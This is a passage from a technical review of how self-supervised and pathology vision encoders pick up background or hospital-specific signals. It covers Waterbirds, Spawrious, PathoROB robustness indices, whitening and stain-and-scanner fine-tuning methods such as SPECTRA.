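Moving a bird to the wrong background lowers DINOv2's accuracy by about 3 points and CLIP's by about 41. For the last column, the team split each encoder's output into the contributions of its attention heads and other parts. They picked the ten parts most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average over the dataset. CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose by 24 points and DINO's by 11, which is direct evidence that their classifiers had been using the background. But CLIP's accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 92.0% to 81.4%.

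The paper doesn't state which classifier it used with each encoder. This matters most for CLIP, which can classify images without any training on the task by comparing them with written descriptions. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested a similar CLIP model on the usual kind of Waterbirds data. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.3% with written descriptions and 61.6% with a linear probe. The 50.7% in the table is closer to the result with written descriptions, so some of CLIP's deficit may come from the classifier rather than the features.

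### The same probe on every encoder

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) provides a fairer comparison because it trains the same kind of linear probe on the last layer of every encoder. It also uses Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures. In the training images, bulldogs are in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds in mountains and labradors in snow. The test images swap these environments between breeds, so a probe that relied only on the background would get every image wrong.

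The last column, from the same study, gives accuracy on Stanford Dogs, a dataset that covers 120 breeds and has no deliberately misleading backgrounds. EVA-02 is an encoder trained partly to reproduce CLIP's features.

| Encoder | Waterbirds, all test images | Spawrious, 4 breeds | Stanford Dogs, 120 breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 95.5% | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| EVA-02 | 90.4% | 50.1% | 82.6% |
| CLIP | 86.0% | 50.4% | 76.9% |
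| MoCo v3 | 74.3% | 35.8% | 72.3% |

DINOv2 is again the most robust. Its features separate 120 breeds with 88.6% accuracy, but a probe trained on misleading backgrounds still gets more than a fifth of the images wrong with only four breeds to choose from. MoCo v3 falls from 72.3% to 35.8%, even though the second task has far fewer possible answers. The generated pictures may be somewhat harder to classify, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. MoCo v3 is also self-supervised, so training without labels doesn't in itself protect against this problem.

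The Waterbirds column is easy to misread because it gives overall accuracy. The standard test set has 5,794 images, of which 4,510 (77.8%) show landbirds. If the team used that set, MoCo v3's probe was less accurate than answering "landbird" every time. DINOv2's accuracy on the worst group could be as low as 59%, despite its overall 95.5%, if all the errors fell in one of the two small waterbird groups.

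### One training image per class

Cazenavette and colleagues also trained probes on a single image per class, either one drawn at random or a "distilled" one, a synthetic image optimised to have the same effect on a probe as the whole training set. At each optimisation step, they took a probe with random weights and computed two gradients, the weight changes that real and synthetic images would each produce. They then adjusted the synthetic pixels so that the two gradients pointed in more similar directions.

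| Encoder | Waterbirds, random | Waterbirds, distilled | Spawrious, random | Spawrious, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.1% | 82.1% | 68.1% | 80.8% |
| EVA-02 | 59.8% | 78.0% | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| CLIP | 71.9% | 77.9% | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 67.4% | 77.8% | 31.8% | 32.7% |

With only one random training image per class on Waterbirds, DINOv2 scores 57.1%, close to the 50% that the background alone would give. The background seems at first to mislead the model. About nine times in ten, both training birds are on their usual backgrounds, and then nothing in the training data distinguishes "waterbird" from "water".

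But Spawrious has the same problem, and there one random image per breed was enough to reach 68.1%. A likelier explanation is that a breed is a narrow visual category, while "waterbird" covers species as different as ducks and pelicans, which one image can't represent well. On CIFAR, DINOv2's features also clustered better by narrow classes than by broad ones.

DINOv2 reached 82.1% with distilled images, but much of its gain over random images may come from the probe learning that landbirds are more common. The other three encoders scored only about 4 points lower with distilled images, at 77.8% to 78.0%. That is almost exactly the share of landbirds in the standard test set, so their probes were probably labeling nearly every image a landbird.

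The Spawrious images distilled with DINOv2 show recognisable dog breeds, while those distilled with MoCo v3 show clear forests and deserts but hardly any discernible dogs.

### Objects without their usual neighbours

Ordinary photographs contain milder versions of the same coincidence. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise objects in unusual company, such as a toaster near a car. They scored every pair of object categories in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, by how often the two appear together:

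NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of images that contain category i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. The score is 0 if the categories are independent, 1 if they always appear together, and −1 if they never do. For each category, the team compared photographs containing its most typical partners with those containing its least typical ones. They also generated 5,523 synthetic scenes, some with combinations that never occur in COCO's training images.

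The table gives results for the base-sized DINOv3 model. The score is F1, which penalises both missed objects and objects wrongly reported.

| Training on COCO | Photographs, typical | Photographs, atypical | Synthetic, typical | Synthetic, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen features | 71.8 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 39.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 79.8 | 74.3 | 89.7 | 67.5 |
| Fine-tuned with unusual objects pasted in | 80.6 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

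The frozen probe loses 8.6 points on real photographs and 23.9 on synthetic scenes when objects appear with unusual partners. For the ordinary fine-tuned model, adding four typical partners to an object lowered the score only from 91.3 to 88.6, while adding four atypical ones lowered it from 92.0 to 48.0, so clutter alone doesn't explain the difference. Poor rendering doesn't explain it either, because people named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes with partners it never has in COCO, while the fine-tuned model fell from 98% to 67%.

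Changing the training images nearly eliminated the gap on synthetic scenes. The model in the last row also trained on a few scenes from the generator that produced the test, so its result needs some caution, but pasting objects without those scenes already reached 94.4. Gairola and colleagues found that such changes had much less effect when the encoder was frozen.

### Why a probe prefers the background

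A probe can follow the background even when the class is perfectly decodable, because training usually penalises large weights. Regularized training minimises

average classification loss + τ‖w‖²

where w contains the probe's weights and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Let λₖ be the variance of the features along their k-th principal direction, and let vₖ = √λₖ · wₖ, which measures how much that direction moves the probe's score across the training images. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the penalty as

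τ Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ

For the same influence on the score, the penalty on a direction with variance 25 is therefore 1/25 of the penalty on one with variance 1. The probe favours directions in which the features vary most, whatever they encode.

The earlier cat-and-dog coordinates can illustrate the effect, with the first number now representing the bird and the second the background. If every waterbird in training is on water, at (1, 5), and every landbird is on land, at (−1, −5), the smallest weights that give these images scores of 1 and −1 are (1/26, 5/26). The background then supplies 25/26 of each score. A waterbird on land, at (1, −5), gets 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, so the probe classifies it as a landbird. The weights (1, 0) would classify all four groups correctly, but their penalty is 26 times as large.

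In Shen and colleagues' four-image example, the same kind of penalty helped transfer by keeping the probe from using a domain coordinate that was useless in training. Here the penalty hurts transfer because the background is useful in training. Tumour slides that come mostly from one hospital create the same problem.

A probe can rely on the background even when the training data includes a few exceptions, which are images that a background rule gets wrong. If the features had only two dimensions, one for the bird and one for the background, these exceptions would force the probe to use the bird. Real features have hundreds more, so a probe can use the background for most images and fit the exceptions through chance details. Holstege and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples, 10% of them exceptions, and a background coordinate with 25 times the variance of the class coordinate.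 Ordinary probes did worse on new data as the number of irrelevant dimensions grew.

Training images that show a class against its less usual background still matter. When Zaazou and Thomas removed all such images from the Waterbirds training set, the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe fell from 61.6% to 24.5% with CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% with SigLIP 2.

This mechanism suggests that DINOv2 is more robust because the background accounts for less of the variance in its features. Zaazou and Thomas ran a related test, but it can't confirm this. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the features of the combined image with the sum of the features of its two parts. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. They suggest that a high value reflects strongly encoded backgrounds. But if object and background vectors are perpendicular,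 an encoder that ignored the background would score 0.71, and so would one that ignored the object, so DINOv2's low value could reflect weak encoding of either one.

### Whitening

If the probe's preference comes from unequal variances, making them equal should remove it. Whitening subtracts the average feature vector, rotates the features onto their principal directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has variance 1, so the penalty no longer favours any of them. Whitening requires no background labels and little computation. The more common step of standardising each original coordinate leaves the correlations between coordinates in place.

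Holstege and colleagues derive how much a whitened probe still uses the background in an idealised case with many images and even more irrelevant dimensions. Let ρ be the correlation between class and background in training, and let σ be the noise in each, relative to a signal of ±1. By their formulas, the background's influence divided by the influence of the class is

ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

When 5% of the training images are exceptions, as in Waterbirds, ρ is 0.9. If the features encode class and background cleanly (σ = 0.1), the background has 4.5% as much influence as the class. If the noise is as large as the signal (σ = 1), the background has 76% as much. As the exceptions disappear and ρ approaches 1, their influence becomes equal, and a bird on the wrong background gets a score near zero. Whitening therefore works best when the class is cleanly encoded and the training data contain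 at least some exceptions.

On real images, the team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and then trained a new linear probe on its features. Whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over leaving them unprocessed and by 23.6 points over standardising them, so standardising evidently lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also improved the average accuracy over the four groups. It helped on CelebA too, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender.

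They found similar results with the original DINO, except that standardising worked about as well as whitening on CelebA. But they had fine-tuned DINO on each benchmark too and didn't test DINOv2, so these results don't establish how much whitening helps a probe on frozen self-supervised features. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 already has a worst-group accuracy of 96.7%, so there is little room for improvement.

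Whitening can also fail when the number of training images is close to the number of feature dimensions, because some directions then have almost no variance, and dividing by it magnifies their noise. Basic whitening performed poorly under these conditions in the simulation, so Holstege and colleagues used a statistical correction that limits the magnification. On a language task, where the misleading cue was negation words, whitening made no significant difference. In a few combinations with other remedies, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

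Whitening helps only if the high-variance directions encode the nuisance. HaoChen and colleagues improved transfer on Living-17 by emphasising those directions instead. The better adjustment depends on whether class or background dominates the features, and a user may not know that in advance.

If the training data contain no exceptions, changing the encoder can do more than rescaling its output. Zaazou and Thomas averaged each bird's features over many random backgrounds, then retrained the encoder to output that average whatever the background. This turns the background from content into style, in the terms of von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem. Worst-group accuracy without exceptions rose from 24.5% to 91.8% for CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% for SigLIP 2. The retraining used birds and backgrounds from the same collections as Waterbirds, which probably helped, but the method also gained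 more than 10 points on natural photographs of birds. The method requires cut-out images of the objects, and it makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds.

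## Tissue images: when the hospital shows more strongly than the disease

In Waterbirds, the misleading cue is an obvious lake or forest. Microscope images of tissue contain a subtler one, because each hospital's laboratory cuts, stains and scans its samples in its own way. The usual stain combines two dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. The exact shades depend on the dyes and the procedure, and colour balance and sharpness vary with the scanner model.

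None of this is related to the disease, so tissue is a cleaner test than art, where style and subject matter are hard to separate. But hospitals also treat different patients, so a fair comparison needs images of each disease from several hospitals or, better, the same piece of tissue stained and scanned in several ways.

Most recent tissue encoders use the training method of DINOv2 or DINOv3, as Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues point out in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). But their developers trained them on tissue images, so results about them apply to the training method and, with one exception below, not to the models Meta released.

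### Five cancer types from five medical centres

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (January 2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen compared ten public encoders on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour samples. They chose cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach from five medical centres, and found slides for 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer and centre. They took ten slides from each available combination and ten small square images, called tiles, from each slide, for a total of 2,000 tiles.

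For each tile, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in feature space. Their robustness index adds up two counts over all tiles and divides one by the other:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value above 1 means that cancer type influences these neighbourhoods more than the centre does. The table also shows how accurately logistic regression, a type of linear probe, predicted each property. (For the two Virchow models, the probe used only the CLS token.)

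| Encoder | Robustness index | Cancer type | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |

Only Virchow2, of the ten encoders, has an index above 1. The gap between the two probe accuracies is harder to interpret, because even a perfect encoder might do worse on cancer type. Every tile is affected by its stain and scanner, but a random piece of tissue may not show which cancer the patient has.

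The errors give stronger evidence. When a k-NN classifier named the wrong cancer, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer, which had tiles from all five centres, so by chance about 20% of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

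### Tiles from the same slide

De Jong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the tiles into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They don't state whether all ten tiles from a slide stayed in the same part. If the tiles were divided at random, about seven of the nine other tiles from a test tile's slide would have been in the training data, and a probe could have predicted the centre from features specific to that slide.

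Slides are easy to identify from these encoders' features, even when they all come from one hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven encoders on nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one institution. A classifier identified a tile's slide 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

They also used k-NN to grade each tile as benign or as one of three cancer patterns. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the stored tiles came from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% when they came from the other eight slides. Always guessing the most common pattern would average about 46% over the nine slides, based on the study's tile counts, so the weakest encoders barely beat this baseline on new slides. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had both the strongest slide signal and the best accuracy on new slides, which fits the prediction from the theory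 of separate class and domain directions that a strong domain signal need not mean poor transfer.

Shared slides may therefore have inflated the probe accuracies in de Jong and colleagues' study, but they can't explain the main findings:

- Each slide has one centre and one cancer type, so recognising it would help a probe predict both.
- A misleading neighbour has a different cancer type from the test tile, so it can't come from the same slide.
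- Slide-mates add equally to the top and bottom of the robustness index, which moves it closer to 1. They can't push it below 1.

Encoders that predicted the cancer type well also tended to predict the centre well. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the cancer predictions rely partly on centre cues. Shared slides could also explain the pattern, because encoders that are good at recognising slides would predict both well.

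### A second robustness index

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, followed later in 2025. It covers about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and others. The team tested 20 encoders, and probes predicted the medical centre with 88% to 98% accuracy.

PathoROB's robustness index uses a different formula, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out in detail. It first excludes tiles from the same slide. Among the remaining nearest neighbours, it counts only those that match the tile in exactly one respect. Let SO be the number with the same class but another centre, and OS the number with another class but the same centre. Then

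RI = SO / (SO + OS)

This ranges from 0, when all informative neighbours match by centre, to 1, when all match by class. The invented counts below, for one tile's 50 nearest neighbours, show how the two formulas differ.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same centre | 20 | 40 |
| Same class, other centre (SO) | 10 | 4 |
| Other class, same centre (OS) | 15 | 6 |
| Other class, other centre | 5 | 0 |
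| De Jong's index | 30/35 = 0.86 | 44/46 = 0.96 |
| PathoROB's index | 10/25 = 0.40 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

When SO equals OS, class and centre are balanced, and the first formula gives 1 while the second gives 0.5. A value of 0.8 therefore means that centre dominates on de Jong's scale but that class dominates on PathoROB's. Centre outweighs class for both encoders under either formula. Encoder B looks nearly balanced only under the first, because neighbours that match in both class and centre pull that index toward 1 and leave the second unchanged.

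Scores on PathoROB's index also depend on the number of classes and centres. Suppose a dataset has two classes and five centres in equal proportions. For any tile, four groups of images share its class but not its centre, and only one group shares its centre but not its class. Features that encoded neither property would score 0.8. With four classes and four centres, they would score 0.5. The index can rank encoders on the same images, but scores from different datasets shouldn't be compared.

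### Twenty tissue encoders and Meta's DINOv2

Grisi and colleagues applied PathoROB's index to 20 tissue encoders and to the base-sized DINOv2 model that Meta trained on web images. Their main dataset, Camelyon, has 20,400 lymph node tiles from breast cancer patients. Each tile's class is either tumour or normal tissue.

They also introduced a measure based on distances. Let a be a tile's average distance to its five nearest neighbours of the same class from other centres, and b its average distance to its five nearest neighbours of the other class from its own centre. The margin is

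(b − a) / (b + a)

A positive margin means that class outweighs centre for that tile. The accuracies in the table come from k-NN tests.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Centre | PathoROB index | Median margin | Tiles with margin at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
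| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2, base | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Hibou-L separates tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy, even though its features reflect the centre more strongly than the disease. For a typical tile, the nearest tile of the same class from another centre is about 2.6 times as far away as the nearest tile of the other class from its own centre. The k-NN test still succeeds because the stored tiles include both classes from every centre, as in the cat-and-dog example.

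Meta's DINOv2 has a higher index than 12 of the 20 tissue encoders, although it has the lowest accuracy for both class and centre. Training on tissue evidently makes both easier to recover, but in many encoders accuracy rises more for the centre. This is possibly because tissue images resemble one another far more than web photographs do, so stain and scanner are among the most obvious differences between them. Two crops of a tile always share the same stain and scanner, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoders similarly learned background colour when crops shared it. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the tissue encoders also differ from Meta's model in size and training details.

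On Camelyon, the index uses each tile's 11 nearest neighbours, most of which share the tile's class and centre. The first neighbour that shares only one of these typically appears at about rank 149. As a result, only 10% to 46% of tiles contribute to a tissue encoder's score, and different encoders are scored on different tiles. The margin avoids this problem by searching as far as necessary. The two measures still rank the encoders almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95.

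Centre accuracy predicts the median margin almost as well (rank correlation −0.94), while class accuracy predicts it much less well (0.56). But this is k-NN accuracy, which already reflects distances, so a linear probe's accuracy might predict the margin less well.

On two other PathoROB datasets, class outweighed centre for the typical tile in nearly every encoder. Median margins ranged from −0.01 to 0.40 on TCGA images and from 0.11 to 0.58 on the other dataset. But the worst tenth of tiles in each dataset had a negative average margin in every encoder.

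The hospital may show more strongly than the disease again when the classes are finer. Grisi and colleagues tested four encoders that produce one vector for a whole slide, using prostate biopsies from two centres. In the simpler of two tests, class outweighed centre for one of the four encoders. When the classes were six grades of cancer, centre outweighed class for all four. The two tests also used different sets of biopsies, so the finer grades may not be the only cause.

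### What the centre signal consists of

For Phikon-v2 on Camelyon, much of the centre signal seems to come from the scanner. Filiot and colleagues grouped the tiles by their features with k-means and compared the groups with the centre and tumour labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match. The index was 0.46 for the five centres and 0.00 for tumour status. In a plot of the two leading directions of variance, the three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud, and the other two, each with its own scanner, formed separate clouds.

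Filiot and colleagues also examined images of the same tissue from seven scanners, using another encoder, H-optimus-0. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, each scanner's points formed a cloud of much the same shape but in a different position. The scanner therefore seems to add a nearly constant shift to the features. If that holds in the full feature space, class directions could stay the same across scanners, and a probe trained on one scanner could still work on another.

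### Why some encoders are more robust

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB, as did models trained with text. Ebbert and Della Corte cite robustness index scores from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 encoders, and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data.

The pattern for size has clear exceptions. On Camelyon, Hibou-L is less robust than the smaller Hibou-B. Midnight-12k, trained only on TCGA images, had the seventh-highest median margin on Camelyon but the highest on the other two datasets. Its training may have helped it on the dataset drawn from TCGA, but Phikon and Phikon-v2 also trained on TCGA images and gained no comparable advantage.

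Training on text could help because captions and medical reports describe the tissue and probably seldom mention the scanner. CONCH, which was trained on captioned tissue images, ties with the much larger Virchow2 for the highest median margin on Camelyon. But MUSK, which was also trained on text, has an index of 0.37, below that of Meta's DINOv2.

Results on skin tumours were similarly mixed. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight encoders on 621 slides of six similar-looking tumour types, from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. The researchers compressed each slide's features to two dimensions and computed a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each hospital's slides form a tight, separate cluster. The lowest score (0.03) and the highest (0.69) both belonged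 to encoders trained with text. PLIP, which scored highest, was trained on image-text pairs from Twitter, so the quality or source of the pairs may matter more than whether an encoder is trained with text.

Encoders whose features clustered less by hospital tended to classify the tumours better. The clustering score accounted for 35% of the variation in accuracy with a trained classifier, and 43% with a simpler one that compared each slide with the average features of each class. With only eight encoders, neither relationship was statistically significant by the usual standard. Virchow2 had the best accuracy with both classifiers, although three encoders had less hospital clustering.

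### When one hospital supplies most of the tumours

A dominant hospital signal is most dangerous when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis in the training data. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues tested this with a PathoROB procedure. They trained linear probes on sets of tiles in which class and centre were increasingly correlated, until one fully predicted the other, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each probe lost. Probes on encoders with higher median margins lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets when the test tiles came from the same centres as the training tiles. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about equally well.

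Holstege and colleagues' analysis of weight penalties would predict this behaviour, since an ordinary probe favours whatever varies most in the features. Dominance matters in practice because, although a probe can recover both class and centre from nearly all these encoders, the balance between the two affects which one it uses when either would fit the training data.

For new centres, the correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85. Grisi and colleagues expected this, because accuracy at an unfamiliar centre also depends on how well the class directions transfer to that centre.

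With better training data, the problem can be much milder. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. A few exceptions in the training data can also help a good deal on Waterbirds.

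### Training on the same tissue under different scanners

DINOv2's augmentations can shift an image's colours, but they don't show the network how the same tissue would look through another scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a method called SPECTRA, which takes such examples from PLISM, a public dataset of thin neighbouring slices of 46 types of tissue. The slices were prepared with 13 staining procedures, and seven scanners digitised each one, producing 91 slides. Software then aligned the slides, so each of 16,278 locations has a tile in every version.

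At each training step, SPECTRA takes tiles from the same 900 locations in two versions of a tissue image. For each tile in one version, the encoder must find the matching tile among the 900 in the other. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so neither can help identify the match. The loss has essentially the same form as the one Kabra and colleagues used to align photographs with depth maps. SPECTRA adapts the encoder with LoRA, as the electron microscope study did, and requires no disease labels.

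The table shows PathoROB's index and k-NN class accuracy, each averaged over three datasets. It also includes the index after the fine-tuning that Filiot and colleagues published in July 2026. The two studies' index values before fine-tuning differ by at most about 0.01.

| Encoder | Index before | Index, SPECTRA | Index, Filiot | Class accuracy before | Class accuracy, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
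| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | – | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | – | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Class accuracy barely changed even when the index changed a lot. The clearest case is Phikon-v2 on Camelyon, where SPECTRA raised the index from 0.02 to 0.78 while class accuracy rose only from 95.5% to 96.5%. Features can therefore carry good class information without a dominant centre signal.

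An index of 0.9 means that class outweighs centre among neighbours that match the image in only one of the two, but a linear probe might still predict the centre accurately. The index therefore doesn't show that an encoder can discard all information about the centre without any loss.

SPECTRA's index gains are also somewhat inflated, because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training each encoder. Other tests avoid this problem. On 38 whole-slide tasks, such as predicting mutations and tumour grades, the average AUC rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038. Predictions of gene activity from tissue images improved slightly on average.

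Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Among the encoders that didn't start high on Camelyon, the original Phikon had the smallest absolute gain there and reached only 0.24. Phikon-v2's k-means clusters, which had followed the centres, now followed tumour status, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67 for tumour status and 0.01 for the centres. The fine-tuning used no images from any of the five centres. Average scores on 63 slide-level tasks rose for all ten encoders, from 54.9 to 56.6 overall. But Filiot and colleagues haven't published the loss or the training data, so other researchers can't check which part of the procedure produces these gains.

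In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also trained a small set of added weights, but with strong augmentations. They report fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting models.

Correcting the features afterwards takes fewer resources than changing the encoder. BIFOLD reports that such corrections substantially reduced hospital-driven errors on PathoROB but didn't eliminate them. Filiot and colleagues argue that a full repair has to change layers deep in the network. They cite their finding that, after fine-tuning, H-optimus-0 could match tiles across scanners about eight layers earlier than before. This shows where the network changed, but gives little evidence of how well subtracting each scanner's shift would correct the final features.

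SPECTRA did worsen results on a test with 32 classes of TCGA images, where scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of encoder and classification method, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Each code TCGA uses for a sample's source combines one institution with one type of cancer, so traces of the source can help identify the cancer. An encoder that lost those traces would score lower even if it kept everything relevant to the disease. Fine-tuning may also have removed some useful biological information, particularly because tiles with different stains come from neighbouring slices that don't contain exactly the same cells. Testing the same classifiers on images of these cancers from hospitals outside TCGA would help separate the two explanations.
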